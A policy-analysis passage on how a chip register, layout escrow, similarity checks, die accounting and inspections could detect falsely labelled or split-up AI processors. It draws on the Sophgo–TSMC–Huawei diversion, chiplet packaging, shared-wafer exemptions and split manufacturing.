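TSMC has become more cautious. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department ordered it to stop shipping to China any AI chips made on 7-nanometre or more advanced processes. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* reports that TSMC also stopped working with PowerAIR, a Singapore company, after an internal investigation. The foundry due-diligence rule followed in January 2025.

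### When a register would have raised the alarm

If designers had already been required to declare their chips when Sophgo sent its layout to TSMC, a verifier given only a description would have learned just what Sophgo chose to claim. TSMC had the same difficulty, and said in its annual report, quoted in the Taipei Times (2025), that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" of who uses the final products.

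TSMC could still have found the description odd. Tom's Hardware argues that the order should have worried TSMC because a little-known company linked to a maker of mining machines had apparently designed a chip with tens of billions of transistors. Heim thinks the design was plainly for AI, so TSMC should not have made it for any company headquartered in China.

How much a false name matters depends on the purpose of the register. Export controls restrict who receives chips, so naming a false designer can defeat them. An agreement that capped the world's AI chips would still have counted all three million dies if Sophgo had declared their function truthfully, though the verifier would have lost track of who had them.

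A verifier could also have followed up on the declared quantity, since three million dies should turn into a great many Sophgo products. The verifier could have asked the packaging house named in the declaration how many dies it had received, then looked for the finished processors on sale or in data centres. This would have worked only after the first shipments, but the orders apparently continued through 2023 and 2024, so it could have exposed the diversion before most of the chips were made.

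A commitment would have added less. Each commitment includes a random number to hide the layout, so the verifier can't search its list of commitments for an unfamiliar die. After the teardown, the verifier would have had to find the registered designs that matched the die's size and process, then ask each owner to open its file. TSMC identified its own customer quickly, so in this case the commitment would mainly have shown that nobody had replaced the file since tape-out.

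Escrow could have provided the earliest warning, before anyone made a mask. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reports that Sophgo's chip closely resembled the Ascend 910, which TSMC had originally made for Huawei. TSMC may already have had the older layout in its archive when Sophgo's arrived. A custodian might have spotted the resemblance by comparing Sophgo's file with known AI processors, but not by just storing it.

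### Comparing a new layout with known designs

The simplest comparison checks for identical tiles, using the hash-tree method without the random numbers. It would catch a company that changed only the name printed on the die. But moving the whole design by one grid step would change the contents of nearly every tile, so the hashes would no longer match.

A more tolerant program would compare floorplans: the size and position of each memory array, each group of connections and each repeated column of computing circuits. Small edits would not hide these. A designer could still defeat this comparison by rearranging the blocks or moving the chip to another process, where every shape is different, so the program should also extract the circuits and compare how their gates connect. This second comparison takes more computing but can recognise a circuit even after its layout has changed completely.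 To defeat it, the company would have to redesign the circuits, which takes far more work than redrawing them.

The reference designs can come from files already in escrow or from chips that the verifier buys and takes apart. In a teardown of a Chinese AI accelerator, *Enflame S60 AI Accelerator Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2026), TechInsights identified the name printed on the computing die, the exact TSMC process used to make it, the types of memory cell and the layout of the digital blocks. A verifier could build a library of floorplans this way without asking any designer for permission.

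Correctly labeled chips also resemble each other, because designers reuse and license many circuit blocks. Two unrelated products may share processor cores, memory controllers and the foundry's standard cells. The program should remove registered third-party IP before calculating a similarity score. It should also expect close matches between successive products from one company.

Comparing every new design with every old one would still produce many false alarms. TSMC made 12,682 different products in 2025. If the program wrongly matched one pair in 10,000, comparing a new design with all of them would produce about 1.3 false matches on average. Comparing new designs with a list of 200 known AI processors would produce a false match for only about one design in 50.

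The shorter list is also more useful, because a match with an AI processor contradicts a declaration that the chip is something else. However, a similarity check finds only borrowed designs, so it would miss a new AI processor that its developer registered as a network switch.

### Kinds of false label

#### A false designer

The verifier can test who designed a chip by asking for its design history. A real design team should have years of circuit revisions and test results, as well as licences for the circuit blocks it bought. The verifier could check the licences against IP suppliers' records and ask the engineers to explain particular design choices. The true designer might lend its files to a front company, but it would also have to lend people who could answer those questions.

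This check would wrongly flag some start-ups and some companies that bought a design or outsourced much of the design work. OpenAI could have looked suspicious because Jalapeño was its first processor and Broadcom did part of the design. A subsidiary that files under its own name to keep a product secret from competitors could look suspicious too.

#### A false purpose

"Cryptocurrency-mining chip" would be a plausible false label for an AI processor, because both kinds of chip repeat the same circuit many times across the die. But Bitcoin mining relies on additions and simple bit operations, and doesn't need large arrays of multipliers or high-bandwidth memory. An examiner who found both of these features in a supposed mining chip would have good reason to reject the label.

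Graphics processors and radio equipment are harder to judge because they also need many multipliers. Chips for cars and robots can run AI models without being meant for data centres. In a separate 2026 report, the House Select Committee on China complains that US controls leave out even the leading AI chips used in Chinese robots. The parties to an agreement would have to decide whether to count such chips before a verifier could call their labels false.

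#### Understated performance

A designer can describe the circuits correctly but declare a clock speed far below the real one. The specimen chip runs at two billion cycles a second. To stay out of the US category for data-centre AI chips, it would have to score less than 5.92 × 720, or about 4,262, so the designer would have to declare a speed below 266 million cycles a second, less than a seventh of the true figure. An examiner who could estimate only that the chip runs at between one and three billion cycles a second would still see that the declaration was false.

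To detect a smaller lie about a chip's speed, the verifier would have to run sample chips at increasing speeds until they made errors. This test could wrongly flag chips that their makers deliberately run slowly to save power or reduce heat, as in cars and battery-powered devices. The verifier should therefore allow some margin above the declared speed and ask how the finished product cools the chip.

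Some companies design weaker chips to comply with the rules. The Chinese designer MetaX developed a downgraded processor, the C280, so that TSMC could make it, according to Reuters reporting cited by TrendForce. If the C280's figures are accurate, it is not falsely labelled. The committee objects in its report that Chinese designers could exploit the transistor limit, but a register would still record such chips correctly. A chip's classification can also be disputed, and the committee gives Enflame's S60 as an example.

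#### Disabled features

A company could register the specimen chip with half its multipliers switched off, declare half the performance, and turn the multipliers on after delivery. For an order of 490,000 processors, that would add almost 500,000 H100-equivalents without any new wafers. The escrowed file would still contain the idle circuits, so the verifier could count everything on the die except parts that inspectors confirmed were permanently disabled. Blown fuses are stronger evidence of permanence than a software setting, but inspectors would need to check that nothing could bypass them.

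Honest chipmakers routinely disable circuits. Large dies often have defects, and a chip with a few spare units can still be sold after the faulty ones are turned off. NVIDIA's H100 uses at most 132 of the 144 processing units on its die, so counting all 144 would overstate its capacity by about 9 percent. A fixed allowance for spares would avoid penalising this practice, though dishonest companies would use the whole allowance.

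#### A departing respin

A company could register a first version that isn't an AI chip and turn it into one through later revisions. Besides comparing layer hashes between revisions, the verifier should compare each version with the first, because small changes can add up. If every revision altered a different 5 percent of the die, ten revisions would change half of it. Once the total change passed an agreed level, the examiner would repeat the full check of what the chip can do.

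Ordinary repairs would sometimes trigger this check. Fixing a timing fault or reducing defects can move wires across much of a chip without changing its function. Comparing the circuits extracted before and after the repair would clear most of these cases, since the gates and their connections would remain nearly the same.

False labels can also appear after manufacture. In one US smuggling case, according to the committee's report, warehouse workers relabelled NVIDIA H100 and H200 processors with the invented brand "SANDKYAN" and classified them as adapters for export. A tape-out register would have described those chips correctly from the start, but catching the smugglers required tracking the finished goods.

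A flag from any of these checks should lead to questions before accusations. If the checks wrongly flagged 2 percent of honest designs, they would produce about 250 false flags in a catalogue the size of TSMC's. If only ten designs in that catalogue had false labels and the checks caught all ten, about 96 percent of the flagged designs would be honest.

### When the foundry or the state takes part

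In the Sophgo case, TSMC reported the finding to US and Taiwanese authorities, and Moolenaar's letter describes TSMC as a company that customers could lie to. A foundry that wanted the business, or acted for its government, could instead accept a design without telling the verifier, so there would be no declaration, no commitment and no file in escrow.

If the foundry instead helped a customer register a decoy design, the two companies' commitments would match, and inspectors could detect the deception only by examining masks, wafers or finished chips.

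| Check | Customer acts alone | Foundry helps | State directs the foundry and its suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the declaration | May expose a weak story | Foundry can support the story | Officials can support it too |
| Similarity search in escrow | Can find borrowed designs | Fails if the file is missing or a decoy | Fails for the same reason |
| Receipt numbers at the mask shop | Work | Work if the mask shop is independent | Fail if the state controls it |
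| Sampling of masks and wafers by inspectors | Can expose a decoy | Works where inspectors have access | Works only at declared sites that the state opens |
| Sales records for high-bandwidth memory | Work | Work | Work if the suppliers are foreign and honest |
| Teardown of a finished processor | Works | Works | Works if inspectors can get a processor |

Receipt numbers help against a dishonest foundry only when someone else makes the masks. An independent mask shop in another country would have little reason to risk its business by making an unregistered set. A foundry with its own mask shop, like the one in the specimen declaration, can avoid this check. Inspectors would then depend on readers they installed at the scanners and on wafers they chose themselves.

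Memory sales offer another way to estimate production. The specimen processor needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 49,000 hidden processors would need 294,000 stacks. If memory makers reported their sales, a verifier could compare those sales with the number of processors that packaging houses declared. The comparison would be inexact because companies hold inventory and some memory is defective, but a large unexplained purchase would be a reason to inspect.

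This method is currently better suited to checking China than the United States. The committee's report describes China as having almost no domestic supply of this memory, and TechInsights found an older generation of it in Huawei's 910C, along with components from Samsung and SK Hynix. Stockpiles could hide some production, though, and the method would work less well as Chinese memory makers improved. The United States already has a domestic supplier, Micron, so China would have less reason to trust the American figures.

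A teardown does not depend on any of these companies. TechInsights found the TSMC die without help from the foundry or Huawei, which exposed a diversion that both TSMC's controls and the US government had missed. If there were a register with escrowed files, the verifier could also search it for the die, and a processor that matched no file would be strong evidence of an unregistered design. Inspectors would still need to obtain such a processor, which is difficult if a government keeps its secret processors in a guarded data centre.

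A state can also obstruct inspections at known sites. According to a letter from members of Congress quoted in the committee's report, US visits to check on chipmaking machines in China need permission from the authorities, can take weeks or months to arrange and take place under escort. With that much warning, a fab could take unregistered wafers off the production line and hide their masks. Wafers spend months in the fab, so unannounced visits would have a good chance of finding a hidden order still in progress.

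None of this helps if inspectors do not know that the fab exists or that it can make advanced chips. The committee's report cites a Reuters report that the Chinese chipmaker Huali was preparing a 7-nanometre line in Shanghai with equipment from unidentified suppliers. For such sites, the best early evidence may be orders for machines, replacement parts and repairs. Even these records can be incomplete. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese fabs were upgrading older ASML machines with second-hand components and outside engineers, whose work might never appear in ASML's records.

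## Split designs: chiplets, shared wafers and divided orders

A company can also get an AI processor past a register without lying about any die. It can divide the processor into dies that are each below the limit and join them later, or split its orders among foundries so that none knows the total.

### How many dies a processor contains

A die can be no larger than the area a lithography machine prints in one exposure, so companies build their largest AI processors from several dies. Chiplets are small dies designed to work together in one package.

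NVIDIA builds its Rubin processor from two compute dies at the size limit, with a fast link between them. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* puts each die at around 800 square millimetres. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*, the MI455X has four compute dies stacked on each of two base dies, which hold cache memory and connections, plus two dies for input and output. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's recent processors have two large logic dies each.

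| Processor | Logic dies in one package | Size |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin | 2 | 336 billion transistors in total |
| AMD MI455X | 12 (8 compute, 2 base, 2 input-output) | 320 billion transistors in total |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2 | About 665 mm² each |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 2 | About 400 mm² each |

The MI455X's dies have fewer than 27 billion transistors each on average, so at least one of them must be below the US limit of 30 billion. The whole processor has more than ten times that many transistors.

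A register that applied the limit to each die separately could therefore pass the parts of a powerful AI processor. Four dies with 10 billion transistors each would pass, but together in one package they would hold 40 billion. Speed limits have the same weakness. At the H100's ratio of speed to transistors, a die with 8 billion transistors would score about 1,580, just under the lowest US threshold for data-centre AI chips. Four of them would score about 6,330, well above the main threshold of 4,800.

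In January 2025, BIS described the risk that a customer could order a die just below the transistor threshold, then hire a packaging house to build it into a product that exceeded the speed limits. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) interprets the November 2026 amendment as an attempt to stop a similar tactic, in which Chinese-backed shell companies in South-East Asia would split up transistor counts and order from Korean and Taiwanese foundries. The article doesn't name a company that did so.

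In its comments on the rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) proposed exempting chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considers unlikely to be used for AI training. But 33 dies just below that limit would together have as many transistors as an MI455X. As a fallback, the association suggested exempting only small chips that have neither high-bandwidth memory nor an equivalent such as a die-to-die connection. That condition would close most of the loophole, and an examiner could check it in the layout file, because a fast connection between dies needs a dense group of contacts.

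### Adding up the package

The remedy is to apply the limit to the finished package, as the US rule does. The verifier may need a different transistor density for each die, because the dies can be made on different processes. For example, AMD's compute dies use TSMC's 2-nanometre process and its base dies a 3-nanometre one, according to Rißka in *AMD Instinct MI455X vorgestellt*.

The foundry knows the density of its process, and the packaging house knows which dies go together, so they have to share information to get the total transistor count. The Semiconductor Industry Association points out that only the company doing the packaging can confirm that count, but BIS also lets companies that only test chips apply for its list of approved packaging houses.

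A verifier would want to know the total before anyone makes masks, so the designer would have to declare a package plan at tape-out. The plan would list every die by its declaration number, the number of copies of each, the memory stacks and the packaging house. The specimen declaration names the other die in the package but has no field for the number of copies of the main die, so a designer could truthfully fill it in the same way for a package with one compute die or four.

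The same die design may also go into several products. Huawei could use the same TSMC-made die alone in its Ascend 910B or in pairs in the 910C. The designer would need to file a plan for each product and say how many dies it expected that product to use.

The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to drop the packaging house's advance statement when a foundry ships wafers to an approved packaging house, because the statement describes a future product. A register could keep the advance statement as a plan and require a second report after assembly, listing the identifiers of the dies in each package. The verifier would then compare the report with the plan.

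The reports should also balance. Every good die that leaves the foundry has to end up in a package, in storage or in the scrap:

dies shipped = dies packaged + dies in stock + dies scrapped

Suppose a foundry ships a million dies for two products, a network card with one die and an AI processor with four. The packaging house reports 300,000 network cards and 150,000 AI processors, which account for 900,000 dies. If inspectors can't find the other 100,000 in storage or scrap, someone may have used them to build 25,000 more AI processors.

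### Dies from several foundries, or from storage

A company can hide the size of an order by dividing it. If it orders 2,500 wafers from each of two foundries, neither knows about the other 2,500. Divided orders can also be innocent, as with Tesla's use of both TSMC and Samsung for its AI5 processor. The verifier can add up the orders if both declarations name the same owner and package plan. If the company orders through two front companies, the verifier has to recognise the circuits that the two designs share, because the layouts will differ between foundries.

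Huawei has obtained dies from two foundries. After losing access to TSMC in 2020, it redesigned its AI compute die for the Chinese foundry SMIC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. It also had the diverted TSMC dies, which SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calls a "Die Bank". SemiAnalysis' production figures of 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025 include dies from both foundries. A verifier with access to only one foundry's records could not have worked out the total.

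Because of the stock, some dies would also have waited more than a year and a half between manufacture and packaging. TSMC told Notebookcheck's sources that production of the diverted chips had stopped in October 2024, but Notebookcheck reported that Huawei had enough TSMC dies to last until the summer of 2026. SemiAnalysis estimated 653,000 of the 910C processors for 2025. Each uses two dies, so they needed about 1.3 million.

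A declaration should therefore stay open until the owner has accounted for every die. The owner could include its stock in the 90-day updates, and inspectors could count and seal stored dies. Dies made before an agreement took effect are harder to track because nobody declared them at tape-out. The verifier would need to get an opening inventory from each government and check it against foundries' past sales, though a state that controlled its own foundry could understate both.

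Inspectors can count high-bandwidth memory as a second check, but Huawei's case also shows how a company can disguise its supply. Notebookcheck reports that Huawei apparently got some memory by desoldering it from other products, which had been loosely packaged for that purpose. A memory maker's records would list those stacks under the other product, so inspectors would have to trace large memory orders to finished goods that customers actually use.

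A die from Taiwan and another from South Korea could also be packaged together in a third country that has not joined the agreement. The verifier could then count each exported die as part of the largest package its connections would allow. A designer could avoid this by using a packaging house that reports to the verifier.

Even an approved packaging company may assemble packages at a site inspectors can't easily visit. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to accept a parent company's statement for packages assembled at its sites in countries under a US arms embargo. Such a statement might be enough for a regulator with power over the parent, but a verifier should also want someone at the site to count the dies.

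### The request to exempt shared wafers

A multi-project wafer carries designs from several customers, who share the cost of the masks. They use it mainly for prototypes. The foundry groups the designs into a scheduled run called a shuttle, and each customer typically gets a few hundred dies.

The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to exempt these chips from the presumption that an advanced chip is for AI, or to accept a foundry's statement that a chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If BIS still wanted some control, the association proposed an exception from the approved-packager requirements for up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per shuttle for each end user. It argued that the dies are too few and too small to support AI applications, and that paperwork for every prototype is a substantial burden.

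Published speeds give a rough test of the claim about size. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) gives Rubin's peak as 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Under the draft treaty's formula, each two-die package scores 50,000 × 4 = 200,000, or about 12.6 H100-equivalents. *AMD’s Instinct MI455X* (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026) gives 40,260 trillion for AMD's processor, or about 10.2 H100-equivalents.

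| What the 600 dies are | Equivalent number of processors | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin compute dies | 300 Rubins | About 3,800 |
| MI455X compute dies, with the other parts from elsewhere | 75 MI455Xs | About 760 |
| Dies with 30 billion transistors, as fast per transistor as Rubin | About 54 Rubins | About 680 |

The first row is an upper bound that a real shuttle could not reach, because an 800-square-millimetre die almost fills the 858 square millimetres of a single exposure and leaves no useful space for other customers. Smaller dies are the more realistic concern because they do fit. The speeds listed are peak speeds, and the calculation assumes that every die works.

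Several hundred H100-equivalents would contribute little to training a leading AI model, but they are far above the draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 16. US rules set a higher threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 controls on foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies apply above 12 million points of total processing performance, or about 760 H100-equivalents. The 30-billion-transistor dies from one shuttle would fall just short of that, and those from two shuttles would exceed it.

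The alternative ceiling of 10 wafers is much looser for small dies. At the specimen chip's transistor density, 10 wafers have enough area for about 4,700 dies with 30 billion transistors each. A customer with a tenth of the space would get only about 470. But the proposal does not set a maximum share, so a customer could take most of a wafer and still call it shared.

The association says there is little risk that someone will later package the dies into a more powerful chip, because each die's transistor count is fixed once the foundry has cut the wafer. But the package's transistor count still depends on how many dies are combined in it. Since the ceiling applies to each shuttle, a company could also collect dies from a dozen shuttles, or have several subsidiaries place orders.

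A verifier could reduce the paperwork without losing information. The foundry could file one list per shuttle that gives every customer, die size and layout commitment. Prototypes below an annual ceiling could skip escrow, if the ceiling applied to a company's total across all shuttles and subsidiaries. That ceiling would be hard to set low enough to stay under the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, because 15 of the dies in the table's last row would exceed it. The prototypes would therefore still need to be on the register. Listing them would also give the verifier early notice of designs that might go into volume production.

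The association also asked to exempt test chips that a foundry makes to check its own process, even if they leave for packaging and then return. A verifier would again want at least a count of these chips, because a company that both designs and manufactures chips could otherwise describe a production run as a test.

### Making the transistors and the wiring in different fabs

Two fabs can also share the production of a single die. In split manufacturing, the first fab makes the transistors and perhaps the lowest layers of wiring, and the second adds the remaining wires. US defence researchers were interested in this approach because they wanted to use advanced commercial foundries without showing them complete military designs. The first fab would have the expensive equipment, and a trusted second fab would make the connections that gave the circuit its function.

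*New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), a paper from the US defence-industry association NDIA, reviewed this method and a related one called functional disaggregation, in which the designer divides a circuit among several chips from different foundries. It quotes the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, on the aim of "disguising the true function, performance, and military relevance of sensitive devices". An evader would want to hide the same things about its chips from a verifier.

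The first fab may be able to infer the missing connections from its part of the design. *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?* (Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2013) describes an attack from that position that correctly restored 96 percent of the missing connections in small test circuits. The attack works because design software places connected gates close together, so the nearest suitable loose end is usually the right one. The paper also describes a defence that rearranges connections to mislead the attacker, and an evader could use similar tricks.

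With only the first fab's layout file, a verifier could count the transistors, measure the memory arrays and look for a million copies of the same small group of gates, such as a multiplier, without reconstructing the whole circuit. If the file included the lowest wires, it would also show many of the connections inside each multiplier. The verifier could not confirm what the blocks connected to, or whether the upper wiring left some of them idle.

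The second fab's file would show the long wires across the chip and the contacts for high-bandwidth memory and other dies. It would not show the number of transistors, and the examiner could only guess at the circuits below from the pattern of wires that reached them. A verifier with access to only this fab could spot a suspicious memory interface but could not estimate the chip's speed.

The register should therefore treat the two files as one design, with a commitment from each fab and a shared declaration number. Wafers that leave a fab before their wiring is complete should be easy to notice, because fabs normally ship finished wafers. Patterned wafers would also stand out in the receiving fab's delivery records, because fabs normally start with blank ones. If one fab were in a country outside the agreement, inspectors at the other could insist on the missing file before work continued.

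### What splitting costs the evader

Split manufacturing is expensive and difficult. NDIA lists problems with aligning one fab's masks with another's patterns and getting their materials to stick together and withstand heat. Each pairing of fabs is effectively a new manufacturing process that needs new circuit blocks to be developed and tested. The paper cites an executive's estimate that the industry spent about $500 million a year developing such blocks for TSMC alone. The fabs would also have to share closely guarded process details. NDIA concluded in 2017 that the method would not be practical in the near future. A government might accept the expense and difficulty for a few secret chips, but it would gain little if inspectors could identify an AI processor from half the layout.

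Using different foundries for the same die costs less, though the designer still has to pay for a second layout and mask set. An evader might also replace one advanced die with several dies made on older processes that the register does not cover. NDIA considered this approach unsuitable for designs that need the highest performance, lowest power use or smallest area, as most AI processors do.

Dividing a processor into identical dies on one advanced process can save money, because one mask set can print all of them and small dies are less likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random at an average of D per square centimetre, the share of dies of area A with no defects is about e^(−DA). At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 67 percent of 200-square-millimetre dies would have no defects, compared with 90 percent of 50-square-millimetre dies. An evader who replaced the large die with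 four small ones would get more working silicon from each wafer and would also pass a limit applied to each die separately.

Huawei seems to have considered yield when it reduced its die size from about 665 square millimetres to about 400. Epoch AI notes that the newer processor is likely to depend much more on SMIC than on TSMC. At the same assumed defect rate, the smaller die size would raise the share of perfect dies from 26 to 45 percent.

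Some of the saving is lost during assembly. AMD's MI455X contains 12 logic dies and 12 stacks of memory. If each of the 24 parts had a 99 percent chance of joining properly, only 79 percent of packages would work, and a failure could waste all the good parts inside. Large packages can be hard to make even for experienced companies. *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026) relays a report that NVIDIA dropped a four-die processor because of manufacturing concerns. But two-die packages are now normal at NVIDIA and Huawei, and AMD uses 12 dies, so a package with several chiplets is no reason for suspicion.

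An evader can escape the package total by putting each die in its own package and connecting them on a circuit board. This lowers performance, because wires across a circuit board carry far less data than links inside a package and use more power for each bit. According to Cozma and colleagues, the MI455X's base dies can supply its compute dies with 54 terabytes of data a second, more than twice what its memory delivers. AMD also added circuits that fetch shared data once and copy it to several computing units, partly to reduce traffic between chiplets.

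The penalty is severe when a large model is spread over many small chips, and much milder when each chip runs its own small model. A limit on an owner's total computing power would cover both cases, since four chips that score 1,580 each add about 6,330 to the total wherever they are installed. Enforcing that limit would require the register to include chips that are individually well below any threshold for an AI processor.
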